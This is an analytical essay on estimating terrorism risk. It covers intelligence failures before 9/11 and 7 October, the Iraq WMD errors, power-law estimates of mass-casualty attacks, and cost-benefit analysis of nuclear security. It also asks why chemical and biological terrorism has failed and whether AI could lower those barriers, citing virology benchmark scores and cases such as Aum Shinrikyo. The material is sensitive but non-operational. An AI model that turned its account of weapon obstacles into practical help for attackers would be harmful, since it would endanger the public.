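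Hardly anyone foresaw the scale of the 9/11 attacks. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before then. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, complained that some officials in effect regarded the group as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, killing 3,000 would have taken 225 to 300 years. Clarke thought the danger was much greater, but even he asked the national security adviser to imagine an attack that killed "hundreds".

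A few months earlier, a former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had written that "catastrophic" terrorism did not represent most of the terrorism the country was likely to face, or most of its costs. He was right that most attacks would not be catastrophic, but catastrophic terrorism did account for most of the costs. People who cite a low base rate today can make the same mistake, because much of the harm may come from a rare, large attack that a base rate taken from quiet years doesn't reflect.

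The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. He had also expected a major attack in July, and none came. The 9/11 Commission put more weight on intelligence agencies' failure to routinely use their long-standing methods for anticipating a surprise attack, which involved working out how an enemy might do it and which signs would reveal the plan. The Commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly applied these methods to al-Qaeda, except to its work on unconventional weapons, so the most careful analysis went to a kind of attack that al-Qaeda did not carry out.

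### The anthrax letters

Within weeks of 9/11, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The letters contained the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and they helped convince the White House that foreign terrorists now had biological weapons.

The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, an army researcher who worked on anthrax, planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of scientists separately reviewed the laboratory work behind the investigation. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI identified the strain correctly, but that the science by itself could not settle where the spores came from. The Associated Press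 (2011) reported that the committee found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated".

If the FBI was right, officials had misjudged the likely attacker more than the danger of the weapon. They worried about foreign groups trying to obtain deadly germs, but the attacker was a government scientist who already worked with such germs. An estimate that starts by counting capable terrorist groups, as Bunn's nuclear model does, would leave him out.

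### Al-Qaeda's biological work

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme was more advanced than American analysts thought. The analysts knew that members had trained in crude methods of making toxins, and believed the group had probably acquired a small quantity of a much more dangerous organism, which the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) calls only "Agent X". They also knew of a building where al-Qaeda could have produced biological agents, but had no evidence that it was doing so.

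After the invasion of Afghanistan, investigators learned that the programme had run for two years before 9/11 at several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. The group apparently had what it needed for limited, basic production of Agent X, although the commission noted doubts about the reliability of some reports. One official at the Counterterrorist Center said the intelligence agencies had "entirely missed" the size of the programme and might never have appreciated it without a few pieces of paper found in Afghanistan.

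In 2000, analysts disagreed about al-Qaeda's weapons capability. Specialists in government weapons programmes thought their counterterrorism colleagues were exaggerating it, because Afghanistan lacked the resources and infrastructure for sophisticated weapons. Al-Qaeda turned out to be working harder on biological weapons than the sceptics believed, but the war in Afghanistan confirmed that it had no large-scale chemical or biological capability and no nuclear device.

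The judgment that al-Qaeda had no nuclear device was correct, but analysts had reached it without any hard data. They were also quick to raise their estimate of the threat. In November 2001 bin Laden told a journalist that he had nuclear weapons, and the CIA soon judged that there was a real possibility of al-Qaeda developing a crude one. In May 2002, government experts still had no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained the necessary material.

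### The warnings before 7 October 2023

Israel had a much more specific warning than the United States had in 2001. In November 2023 Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. The roughly 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones that would disable cameras and guns along the border, and a mass assault by gunmen. Officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

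On 7 October the attackers followed much of the plan and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli commanders had assumed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. The army's own inquiry, published in 2025, concluded that it had misread the group's intentions and underestimated its abilities. The two mistakes reinforced each other. The plan looked like a fantasy if Hamas did not want a war, and rehearsing it did not seem to show serious intent if Hamas could not carry it out.

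We can't use these cases to estimate how often officials should believe a warning, because investigators study the dismissed warnings that came true and not those that came to nothing.

### Did one mistake about Iraq cause the next?

American intelligence agencies have both greatly underestimated and greatly overestimated the threat from Iraq. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been trying many ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

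In October 2002, US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated the threat from Iraq. They told policymakers that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade, that it had biological weapons and mobile factories to make them, and that it probably had chemical weapons, with stocks of up to 500 tonnes. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme since 1991. They also found no biological stockpiles or mobile factories, and no substantial chemical stockpiles.

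The WMD Commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes the discovery of 1991 as "a major influence" on the agencies' later assessments. The best evidence for this is how analysts treated facts that didn't fit their view of Iraq. Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. They had learned in 1991 that Iraq was good at hiding things, so they took evidence of its innocence to mean that it was hiding something.

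That was a mistake in reasoning, even if Iraq was very good at hiding things. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret programme at 50 percent, and inspectors would miss such a programme four times out of five. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance should fall to 44 percent. The drop is small because the inspectors are unreliable, but finding nothing can't make a secret programme more likely.

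The timing suggests that the first error was not enough to cause the second. The agencies learned of their mistake in 1991, but through the mid-1990s they judged that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, and as late as 1997 they reported no firm evidence that it had. They also didn't all accept the centrifuge theory in 2002, even though they shared the same history.

Bad information explains much of the change. The claims about mobile biological factories came almost entirely from an informant, code-named Curveball, who made them up. Military intelligence officers failed to check his story, and CIA analysts relied on it too heavily because it matched what they already believed. The agencies had also collected very little reliable information of their own, and they didn't tell policymakers how little they had. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the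 analysts' judgments.

The earlier mistake therefore probably contributed to the later one by making analysts too willing to believe weak evidence about Iraq, but it did not supply that evidence. Having been wrong about a threat can also make people too skeptical. Someone embarrassed by the false alarms about terrorism after 2001 could too readily dismiss good evidence about AI misuse.

### How likely was an attack as large as 9/11?

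The harm from terrorist attacks has a heavy tail, which means that a few very large attacks account for much of the total. An attack can easily kill ten times as many people as the average attack, and a few kill a hundred times as many, whereas nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether 9/11 was a freak event or one we should expect given the pattern of smaller attacks. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They counted 9/11 as the 2,749 deaths in New York and removed it from the data before doing the calculation. The largest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

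They fitted a curve only to the larger attacks, because otherwise the thousands of small ones would determine its shape. For the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, a curve called a power law fits well:

chance that one of these attacks kills at least x people = (x / 10)^−1.4

According to this formula, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 25 times as rare. About one in 25 of these attacks kills at least 100 people, one in 630 kills at least 1,000, and one in 2,600 kills at least 2,749. The chance that at least one of 994 attacks is that large is:

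1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^994 = 32 percent

The formula also implies that attacks at least as large as 9/11 make up only one in 2,600 of the attacks that kill ten or more people, but would cause about 11 percent of the deaths in the long run.

The true curve is uncertain, partly because the record depends on luck. Clauset and Woodard created 10,000 alternative records by drawing attacks at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and fitted a new curve to each. They also tried two other standard curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, under which very large attacks are rarer.

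| Curve | Chance of at least one 9/11-size attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen afresh each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All three kinds of curve fit the data acceptably, so the estimate is between 11 and 35 percent. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gives 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. An attack as large as 9/11 was therefore a realistic possibility over those forty years, though not the most likely outcome.

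Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more. If the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as it did in 2007, the chance of another 9/11-size attack somewhere was 19 to 46 percent. With 400 attacks a year it was 4 to 12 percent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 percent. No single terrorist attack in those years is known to have killed as many people as 9/11. This is weak evidence for or against the method, because the middle forecast gave a 54 to 81 percent chance of no such attack.

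### How reliable are these estimates?

Other statisticians agreed that 9/11 was not obviously a freak event but questioned how well anyone could estimate its probability. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, pointed out that most of the range in the forecasts comes from uncertainty about how many attacks there will be, not from the choice of curve. Mohler's model of attack frequency supported the middle scenario.

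The choice of curve can still change the estimate greatly. When Clauset and Woodard separated attacks by weapon, explosives had the highest chance of producing a 9/11-size attack, at 37 percent over the forty years. Mohler noticed that their curve fitted the 40 or 50 deadliest bombings poorly, which are the most relevant ones. Fitting a separate curve to the bombings that killed at least 80 people cut the estimate to about 4 percent. That figure is uncertain too, because it is based on 43 bombings and Mohler chose the cut-off by eye.

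Mohler also asked whether every kind of weapon could produce attacks as deadly as the formula allows. With 994 attacks, the formula gives a 5 percent chance that the worst kills more than about 12,000 people, and a 1 percent chance of more than about 37,000. It is hard to see how attackers with knives or guns could kill that many. If they can't, it is wrong to treat all attacks as draws from the same distribution.

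Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in a comment with the same title, tested the intervals on simulated data with known true values. A 90 percent interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The intervals roughly met that standard in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained the true value only 64 and 71 percent of the time. Clauset and Woodard's reported range of uncertainty may therefore be too narrow.

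In a rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard (2013) defended the power law as the only one of these curves with a published explanation of why terrorist attacks might follow it. They added that more flexible curves can fit chance patterns in the data. But they acknowledged that there is no clear statistical rule for choosing between curves that fit about equally well but give different estimates.

Even the highest of their historical estimates, 56 percent when they fitted a separate curve to each type of weapon, would not justify the new security spending. A 56 percent chance over forty years is about 0.02 attacks a year worldwide. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the spending breaks even if terrorists would mount 0.75 attacks like 9/11 each year in a United States with no security, of which about 0.4 would get past the older measures. That 0.4 is about 20 times the worldwide estimate, and it is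 for the United States alone.

This method also can't be used to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack. Extending the power law to attacks that kill 100,000 people gives about one every 16,000 years at the average rate of attacks from 1968 to 2007, but this assumes that ordinary attacks sometimes grow to that size. A nuclear attack would depend on whether a group could get a bomb, and the database contains no nuclear attacks from which to estimate that. It does contain some chemical and biological attacks, which gave a 2.3 percent chance of one the size of 9/11 over the forty years, with an interval from zero to 8.5 percent. An AI model that made such attacks easier would change the process that produced these figures, so they are only a starting point.

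### Could the risk of a nuclear attack justify the spending?

Suppose that a nuclear explosion in an American city would cost $5 trillion, and that the new security spending would cut the risk by 50 percent. Using the same method as Mueller and Stewart, the break-even chance is:

$75 billion / (0.5 × $5 trillion) = 3 percent a year

Experts' estimates fall above and below that figure. In Lugar's survey, the average estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 percent, or 3.4 percent a year. The median was 20 percent, or 2.2 percent a year.

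| Yearly chance of the attack | Benefit of the new spending | Benefit minus the $75 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (Lugar average) | $85 billion | $10 billion |
| 3% (break-even) | $75 billion | 0 |
| 2.2% (Lugar median) | $55 billion | −$20 billion |
| 1% | $25 billion | −$50 billion |

The spending is therefore worthwhile if we use the average answer but not if we use the median. The average depends heavily on four experts who were certain of an attack. Without them, it falls to just under 3 percent a year, and the spending no longer pays for itself.

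We can't soon learn from experience which estimate is right, because it would take about 250 years without a nuclear attack to favour an estimate of 2.2 percent a year over one of 3.4 percent by 20 to 1.

The verdict depends on this one disputed probability only if we accept the other two inputs, the size of the loss and the reduction in risk, and both favor the spending. The insurance model that RAND used for the border rule put the loss from its worst nuclear scenario at $625 billion, which would raise the break-even chance to 24 percent a year. The model left out indirect damage to the economy, though, so the true loss could be much higher. Much of the $75 billion also pays for measures that would do little to stop a nuclear bomb, such as screening airline passengers. If the spending cut the nuclear risk by 10 percent instead of 50, the break-even chance would be 15 percent a year, even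 with the original loss estimate.

The survey figures don't quite fit the calculation either. Lugar asked about an attack anywhere in the world, by a government or by terrorists, so the chance of a terrorist attack on the United States must be lower. But the experts were presumably allowing for the security that already existed, whereas the break-even figure is calculated as if there were none. Correcting for this would make the comparison more favourable to the spending, but nobody knows which of the two corrections is larger.

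Dividing up the budget is more useful than arguing about the probability. If a $5 billion programme to secure uranium and detect smuggled bombs cut the risk of a $5 trillion attack by 25 percent, it would break even at a yearly attack probability of 0.4 percent, far below either of Lugar's figures. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an attack at only 1 percent should still pay for it. The fear of nuclear terrorism can therefore justify a good deal of spending on nuclear security without justifying the rest of the $75 billion.

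A programme that passes this test must still be weighed against others. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show that simple cost-benefit analysis fails when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because preventing each one may be worth its cost on its own while preventing all of them is not. Each large programme leaves people poorer, so money spent on preventing nuclear terrorism makes it harder to afford preventing a pandemic.

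### Are extreme events an excuse to avoid analysis?

In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) respond to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's argument that rare, unexpected shocks, which he calls Black Swans, produce almost everything important in social life. They argue that an event such as 9/11 has large consequences mainly because of how people react to it, and they think that shocking events stop people from weighing costs and probabilities. In 1985, a bomb destroyed an Air India flight from Canada and killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did on 9/11, but it responded with a police investigation and tighter airport security rather than war.

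Mueller and Stewart also argue that people wrongly treat such events as signs of more to come. After 9/11, American intelligence officials were almost unanimous that a second and more destructive wave of attacks was imminent. No such wave came, but the share of Americans worried that terrorists would harm them or their family, about 40 percent at the end of 2001, had scarcely changed more than a decade later. Mueller and Stewart conclude that this fear makes it very hard to cut security measures that don't work, because any cut seems to make people less safe.

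This is a good account of what went wrong after 2001. It also rebuts the argument that a nuclear attack would be so terrible that its probability doesn't matter, which is probability neglect. But it doesn't apply to someone who estimates the probability at 3.4 percent a year, multiplies it by the loss and compares the result with the cost. This is the kind of analysis Mueller and Stewart recommend, so to rebut it, they have to show that one of the numbers is wrong.

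Skeptics of the terrorism threat are also too quick to call the largest attacks aberrations. Mueller (2004), in *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, noted that apart from 9/11 no terrorist attack had killed more than 329 people. The Sinjar bombing killed about 500 people in 2007, and Hamas killed about 1,200 in 2023. In 2016 Mueller and Stewart argued that because Black Swans are outliers, they are more likely to be aberrations than harbingers. But Clauset and Woodard tested whether 9/11 was an outlier and found that the pattern of smaller attacks made one attack of that size in forty years fairly plausible.

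If they are right, 9/11 should have changed people's estimates much less than it did. The attack did not show that a wave of similar attacks was coming, but it gave no reason to leave attacks of that size out of the calculation. An analyst in 2000 who had studied the sizes of earlier attacks could have estimated a small but real chance of such an attack, and would have had no reason to raise that estimate much in 2002.

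## Why have unconventional weapons killed so few people in terrorist hands?

Terrorists have killed few people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mostly because chemical and biological weapons are hard to make and use well, while guns, trucks and ordinary bombs are easy to use and can kill many people. Police work, bad management within terrorist groups and a shortage of people who want mass death explain much of the rest. AI could plausibly reduce the difficulty that comes from a lack of knowledge, but its effect on the other causes is less obvious.

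*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyses a database of 565 events from 1990 to 2020 in which a group or individual acting independently of any state used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or planned or threatened to. The events killed 980 people, or about 32 a year worldwide. Chemical agents account for 965 of the deaths, biological agents for 19 (a few count under both headings), and radiological and nuclear weapons for none. The Sinjar truck bombing of 2007 killed about half as many people as all 565 events combined, and Hamas killed more than 980 people in one day in 2023.

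Many of the 565 events were never likely to kill anyone. The agent was butyric acid, which mainly smells bad, in 26 of them and sewage in four. The average of fewer than two deaths per event therefore doesn't show how deadly a serious attempt would be, and the groups that tried hardest are a better guide.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had money and scientists, and it wanted to kill on a huge scale. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) put the cult's assets at more than $1 billion and its membership at 40,000 to 60,000, most of them in Russia. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should bring it about.

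The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace, and in 1993 it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. One member slipped into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a harmful strain of either bacterium.

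Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent, sarin, did work. It killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, where it also injured more than 6,000. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, points out that the subway attack caused only a small fraction of the casualties it might have, so its toll is not an upper limit for such an attack.

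Japanese police had strong evidence against the Aum cult four months before the subway attack. *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* reviews a book by Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation. After the Matsumoto attack, local police treated an innocent resident as their main suspect. By August 1994, investigators knew that the casualties included a judge who was hearing a civil case about Aum. On 16 November, a police laboratory found traces of sarin in soil collected near the cult's compound.

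The police still took until March to schedule a raid. They worried that officers would die, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They also wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, who had no jurisdiction until the cult kidnapped a man in the capital in February. Two days before the raid, Aum attacked the subway, apparently to create a diversion. Six Aum followers served in the Tokyo police, so somebody may have tipped the cult off. American agencies had paid the cult little attention; a senior law enforcement official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen".

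### Chlorine, mustard gas and ricin

Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the network responsible, told the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen that people were dying in the blasts but "nobody is dying from chlorine". Bergen recounts this in a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center. Columb Strack's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (2017), also published by the center, likewise concludes that the chlorine made the bombs no deadlier than explosives alone.

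The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, had far greater resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. It became the first non-state group to make a banned chemical warfare agent and fire it in shells and rockets. Strack cites at least 76 chemical attacks over three years, although many of the reports are unverified. UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use* reports that UN investigators had information on at least 13 attacks and unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Strack judges that the weapons frightened and harassed soldiers but were no more lethal than ordinary mortars and rockets.

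Death tolls understate the harm these weapons did. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a medical paper that also reviews unconventional attacks, reports that rockets filled with mustard gas injured 1,500 people in Kirkuk in 2016. UN investigators found cancers, miscarriages and chronic illness after an attack on the nearby town of Taza Khurmatu.

Islamist plotters in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025 hoped to make the poison ricin, but none of them used it on anyone. Leitenberg dismisses as "all spurious" the reports that al-Qaeda's offshoots in Britain, France and Iraq had produced ricin. He also calls al-Qaeda's own anthrax project in Afghanistan "incompetent in the extreme". The WMD Commission found the project more advanced than American analysts had thought, but those analysts had expected so little that both assessments could be right.

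| Case | Resources | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological, 1990–93 | Over $1 billion, trained scientists | Repeated releases | None known |
| Aum, sarin, 1994–95 | The same | Attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo | 21 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | An insurgent network | A series of chlorine bombs | Few if any from the gas |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | An army and a taxable population | At least 76 reported chemical attacks | No reliable total |
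| Ricin plots, 2003, 2018, 2025 | Individuals with links to larger groups | No attack | 0 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | One man with guns | Mass shooting | 49 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | One man with a truck | Drove into a crowd | 14 |

A man with a rented truck killed as many people in New Orleans as a cult with a billion dollars did on the Tokyo subway. The Orlando gunman, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did.

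### Which explanations fit these cases?

The best evidence that skill matters is that Aum's leaders, with the same money and motive for both programmes, succeeded with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed members of the cult. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked that feel. The anthrax letters also fit this explanation, because the man the FBI held responsible had worked with anthrax for twenty years.

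Aum was also badly run. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara, and some of them drove the trucks themselves. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the weapons, and warns that a later group may be less inept. A well-managed group with the same money might have got further, so the cult is a weaker precedent than sceptics sometimes suggest.

Pressure from the authorities stopped or delayed several programmes. In 1990 Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled weapons facilities that the police did not know existed. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine attacks stopped after the arrest of a key figure, and American forces weakened the Islamic State's programme by capturing one of its leading experts and bombing the sites he identified. But pressure can't explain why Aum's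 germs harmed nobody when the cult released them. Police collected samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell during one release in 1993, but didn't test them until after the subway attack.

Most terrorists also prefer weapons they can rely on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, CSIS, July 2026) reports that guns and bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. A failed experiment wastes money and can expose the group. The Islamic State came to rely on small drones that dropped explosives, which disrupted enemy troops about as well as gas did and were cheaper and easier to use. This preference for conventional weapons is partly a result of how difficult the alternatives are, so some terrorists might choose differently if the alternatives became easy.

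The explanation that few people want mass death is the hardest to test, because nobody can count those who would like to kill thousands but never try. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that most groups, even the Islamic State, have supporters they don't want to harm, and that a large biological attack would be too unpredictable to serve a political aim. The Islamic State's propaganda fits this view, since it apparently doesn't mention the group's chemical attacks or plans for more, according to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center. But Aum did want mass death, and in 2003 a Saudi cleric gave religious approval for using unconventional weapons against large numbers of American civilians.

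### Which obstacles could AI lower?

AI is most likely to help with knowledge and troubleshooting. Aum's chief biologist had scientific training, but in the wrong specialty. A model that can diagnose faults in laboratory work might have filled some of that gap, but it could not have given him practice. The main technical uncertainty about AI and biological weapons is how much written advice can make up for inexperience.

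One past case resembles a novice getting expert help from a chatbot. In 2017 two brothers in Sydney received instructions for a poison-gas device from an Islamic State controller in Syria. Police stopped the plot and said the pair were still "a mile and a half away" from a working device, according to Strack. Remote guidance did not quickly turn these two novices into competent attackers, but this is only one case, and the controller may have had little expertise.

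AI could also make a plot easier to run and hide. CSIS expects AI to let individuals and small groups do work that used to need more people and expertise. With fewer people involved, there are fewer who might exaggerate their progress or talk to the police. But anyone who asks a commercial chatbot for help may leave evidence, and governments can also use AI for surveillance, so it is unclear whether plotters or governments will gain more.

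It is not obvious how AI would make many more people want to cause mass death, though Byman and Subrahmanian worry about chatbots that validate the grievances of isolated users. Terrorists will also probably keep preferring simple weapons even if the alternatives improve somewhat, because someone who can kill 49 people with legally bought guns has little reason to spend months in a laboratory unless he wants to kill thousands.

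Bleek thinks Aum would probably have failed even with a harmful strain, because it would have struggled to grow the bacteria, would have infected its own members and would have spread the material badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a group must get past four such obstacles and has a one-in-five chance at each. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 625. If AI raises the chance at two of the obstacles to one in two, the overall chance rises more than sixfold but is still only 1 in 100. If AI raises it at all four, the overall chance is 1 in 16. The danger therefore depends heavily on how many of the obstacles are due to missing knowledge. A group that is good at one step is also likely to be good at the others, so a competent group would do better than this multiplication suggests.

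Past deaths from unconventional weapons are a poor guide to how much harm a successful attack would do. In two-thirds of the 123 biological events that Tin and colleagues examined, the agent was ricin, anthrax or botulinum toxin, none of which spreads readily from person to person. Those cases provide some evidence about how often people try and fail, but almost none about how many would die if someone released a contagious virus.

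### The debate among terrorism scholars in 2026

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, security researchers at Coventry University, doubt that AI will suddenly and greatly expand what terrorists can do. In a May 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center, they accept that it makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they see little evidence that terrorists could feasibly turn a chatbot's answer into a new kind of attack. Terrorists have quickly adopted new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but for weapons they usually adapt whatever is cheap and available. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA set off bombs with a pocket timer sold to remind drivers about parking meters.

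Cyberterrorism is a useful precedent. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with "a few key strokes on the computer", but Glazzard and colleagues write that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists killed people with knives and vehicles, and the researchers who had studied livestreaming on social media turned out to have chosen the right technology to study.

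They think exaggerated warnings do harm. Money and attention spent on AI-enabled terrorism are not available for other dangers, and the fear of terrorists with unconventional weapons helped to justify the invasion of Iraq. In 2009, Leitenberg also worried that constant warnings would advertise biological weapons to terrorists. But after Asahara's own programme failed, he decided that the Americans were exaggerating the danger to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

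The Coventry argument is weakest in its claim that chemical and biological weapons will still need a great deal of skill. They did in every past case, but it is disputed whether AI can now supply some of that skill.

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI mainly to strengthen existing trends, such as online propaganda and attacks by lone individuals. They predict a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than many more sophisticated attacks. They make an exception for cults and for people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who hate society and have no supporters to lose. They think the small chance of catastrophe from these groups justifies sustained vigilance. These few people could account for much of the expected loss.

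Bergen is the most worried of the three. He thinks officials after 9/11 were wrong to expect mass killing with unconventional weapons, because the barriers were so high, but that AI and synthetic biology are now likely to lower them. This is a reasonable way to treat the old forecasts, and some earlier sceptics accepted that the barriers might fall. The 2010 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that disputed the Graham-Talent commission's warning also said that advances in biology might gradually bring such weapons closer to terrorists' reach.

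Bergen's evidence that the barriers are falling is mixed. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program, but these were not pathogens, and Bergen accepts that such work is highly complex and requires special laboratories. He also argues that terrorists are educated enough to use the new tools. In a 2006 study of 79 terrorists behind five major attacks, he and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and that most of those had studied scientific or technical subjects. Many terrorists might therefore be able to follow a model's advice. But general scientific education has never been enough by itself, since well-educated terrorists have existed for decades without producing an effective biological weapon.

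### Are AI executives more believable than politicians?

Bergen writes that the danger feels like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because the people raising the alarm now run AI companies. He quotes a warning by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. The quotation comes from an open letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026), which Amodei and dozens of scientists and security experts also signed. Bergen leaves out the letter's next sentence, which calls the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

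In a letter, rival AI executives asked Congress to make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, check their orders and customers. Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reported the request more broadly, as a call for laws to stop people using AI to make bioweapons. Other firms would have to do the checking, so the AI executives gave up very little by signing.

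AI companies have commercial reasons both to give and to avoid warnings about misuse. A company that says its product could help someone commit mass murder invites regulation and lawsuits, so the warning looks like an admission against interest. But the company is also signaling to investors and customers that its product is very powerful, and strict rules can help large companies that can afford to comply. An outsider can't tell from the warning alone which motive is stronger.

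Executives see test results from models that nobody else can use yet, so they can judge what a model can do better than politicians can. But they have no special knowledge of how many people want to kill thousands, or of how often an amateur would fail in a real laboratory.

People can sincerely believe in a threat and still be wrong about it. Bergen himself notes that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after 9/11. Cheney evidently believed in the danger, yet the administration went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Sincere AI executives with access to secret test results could be as wrong as those politicians were with access to secret intelligence.

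The other signatures are better evidence, but for a different claim, that screening DNA orders is a worthwhile precaution. Leaders of DNA companies signed, although many of the largest suppliers already screen their orders, and a legal requirement would impose the same cost on competitors that don't. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation letter states that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, so Kapoor's signature shows that he supports the precaution, not that he believes AI has made an attack likely.

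## What do experiments and recorded cases show about AI misuse?

AI models now beat experts on written tests of virology, and they help novices a good deal with biology tasks that need only a computer. In the one large laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it. However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Terrorists have used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but no mass-casualty attack with an unconventional weapon is known to have involved it. Most of the recorded harm comes from cybercrime, espionage and influence campaigns.

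### What can the models do?

An exercise from 2022 shows how far a capability can be from a weapon. At the request of a Swiss government institute, a scientist at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, took an AI model built to design safe drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead. Within hours it generated thousands of potentially very toxic compounds. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a terrorism scholar, objected that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them, or that they would be stable and effective. Drug companies search in the same way and find few compounds worth producing among millions of candidates. Cronin's objection is strong for new weapons but weaker for known ones, because somebody has already shown that those work.

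Most current biology tests cover known pathogens. The Virology Capabilities Test covers fixing problems in laboratory work, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement from a list. Experts average 22 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September. On two longer tasks on planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

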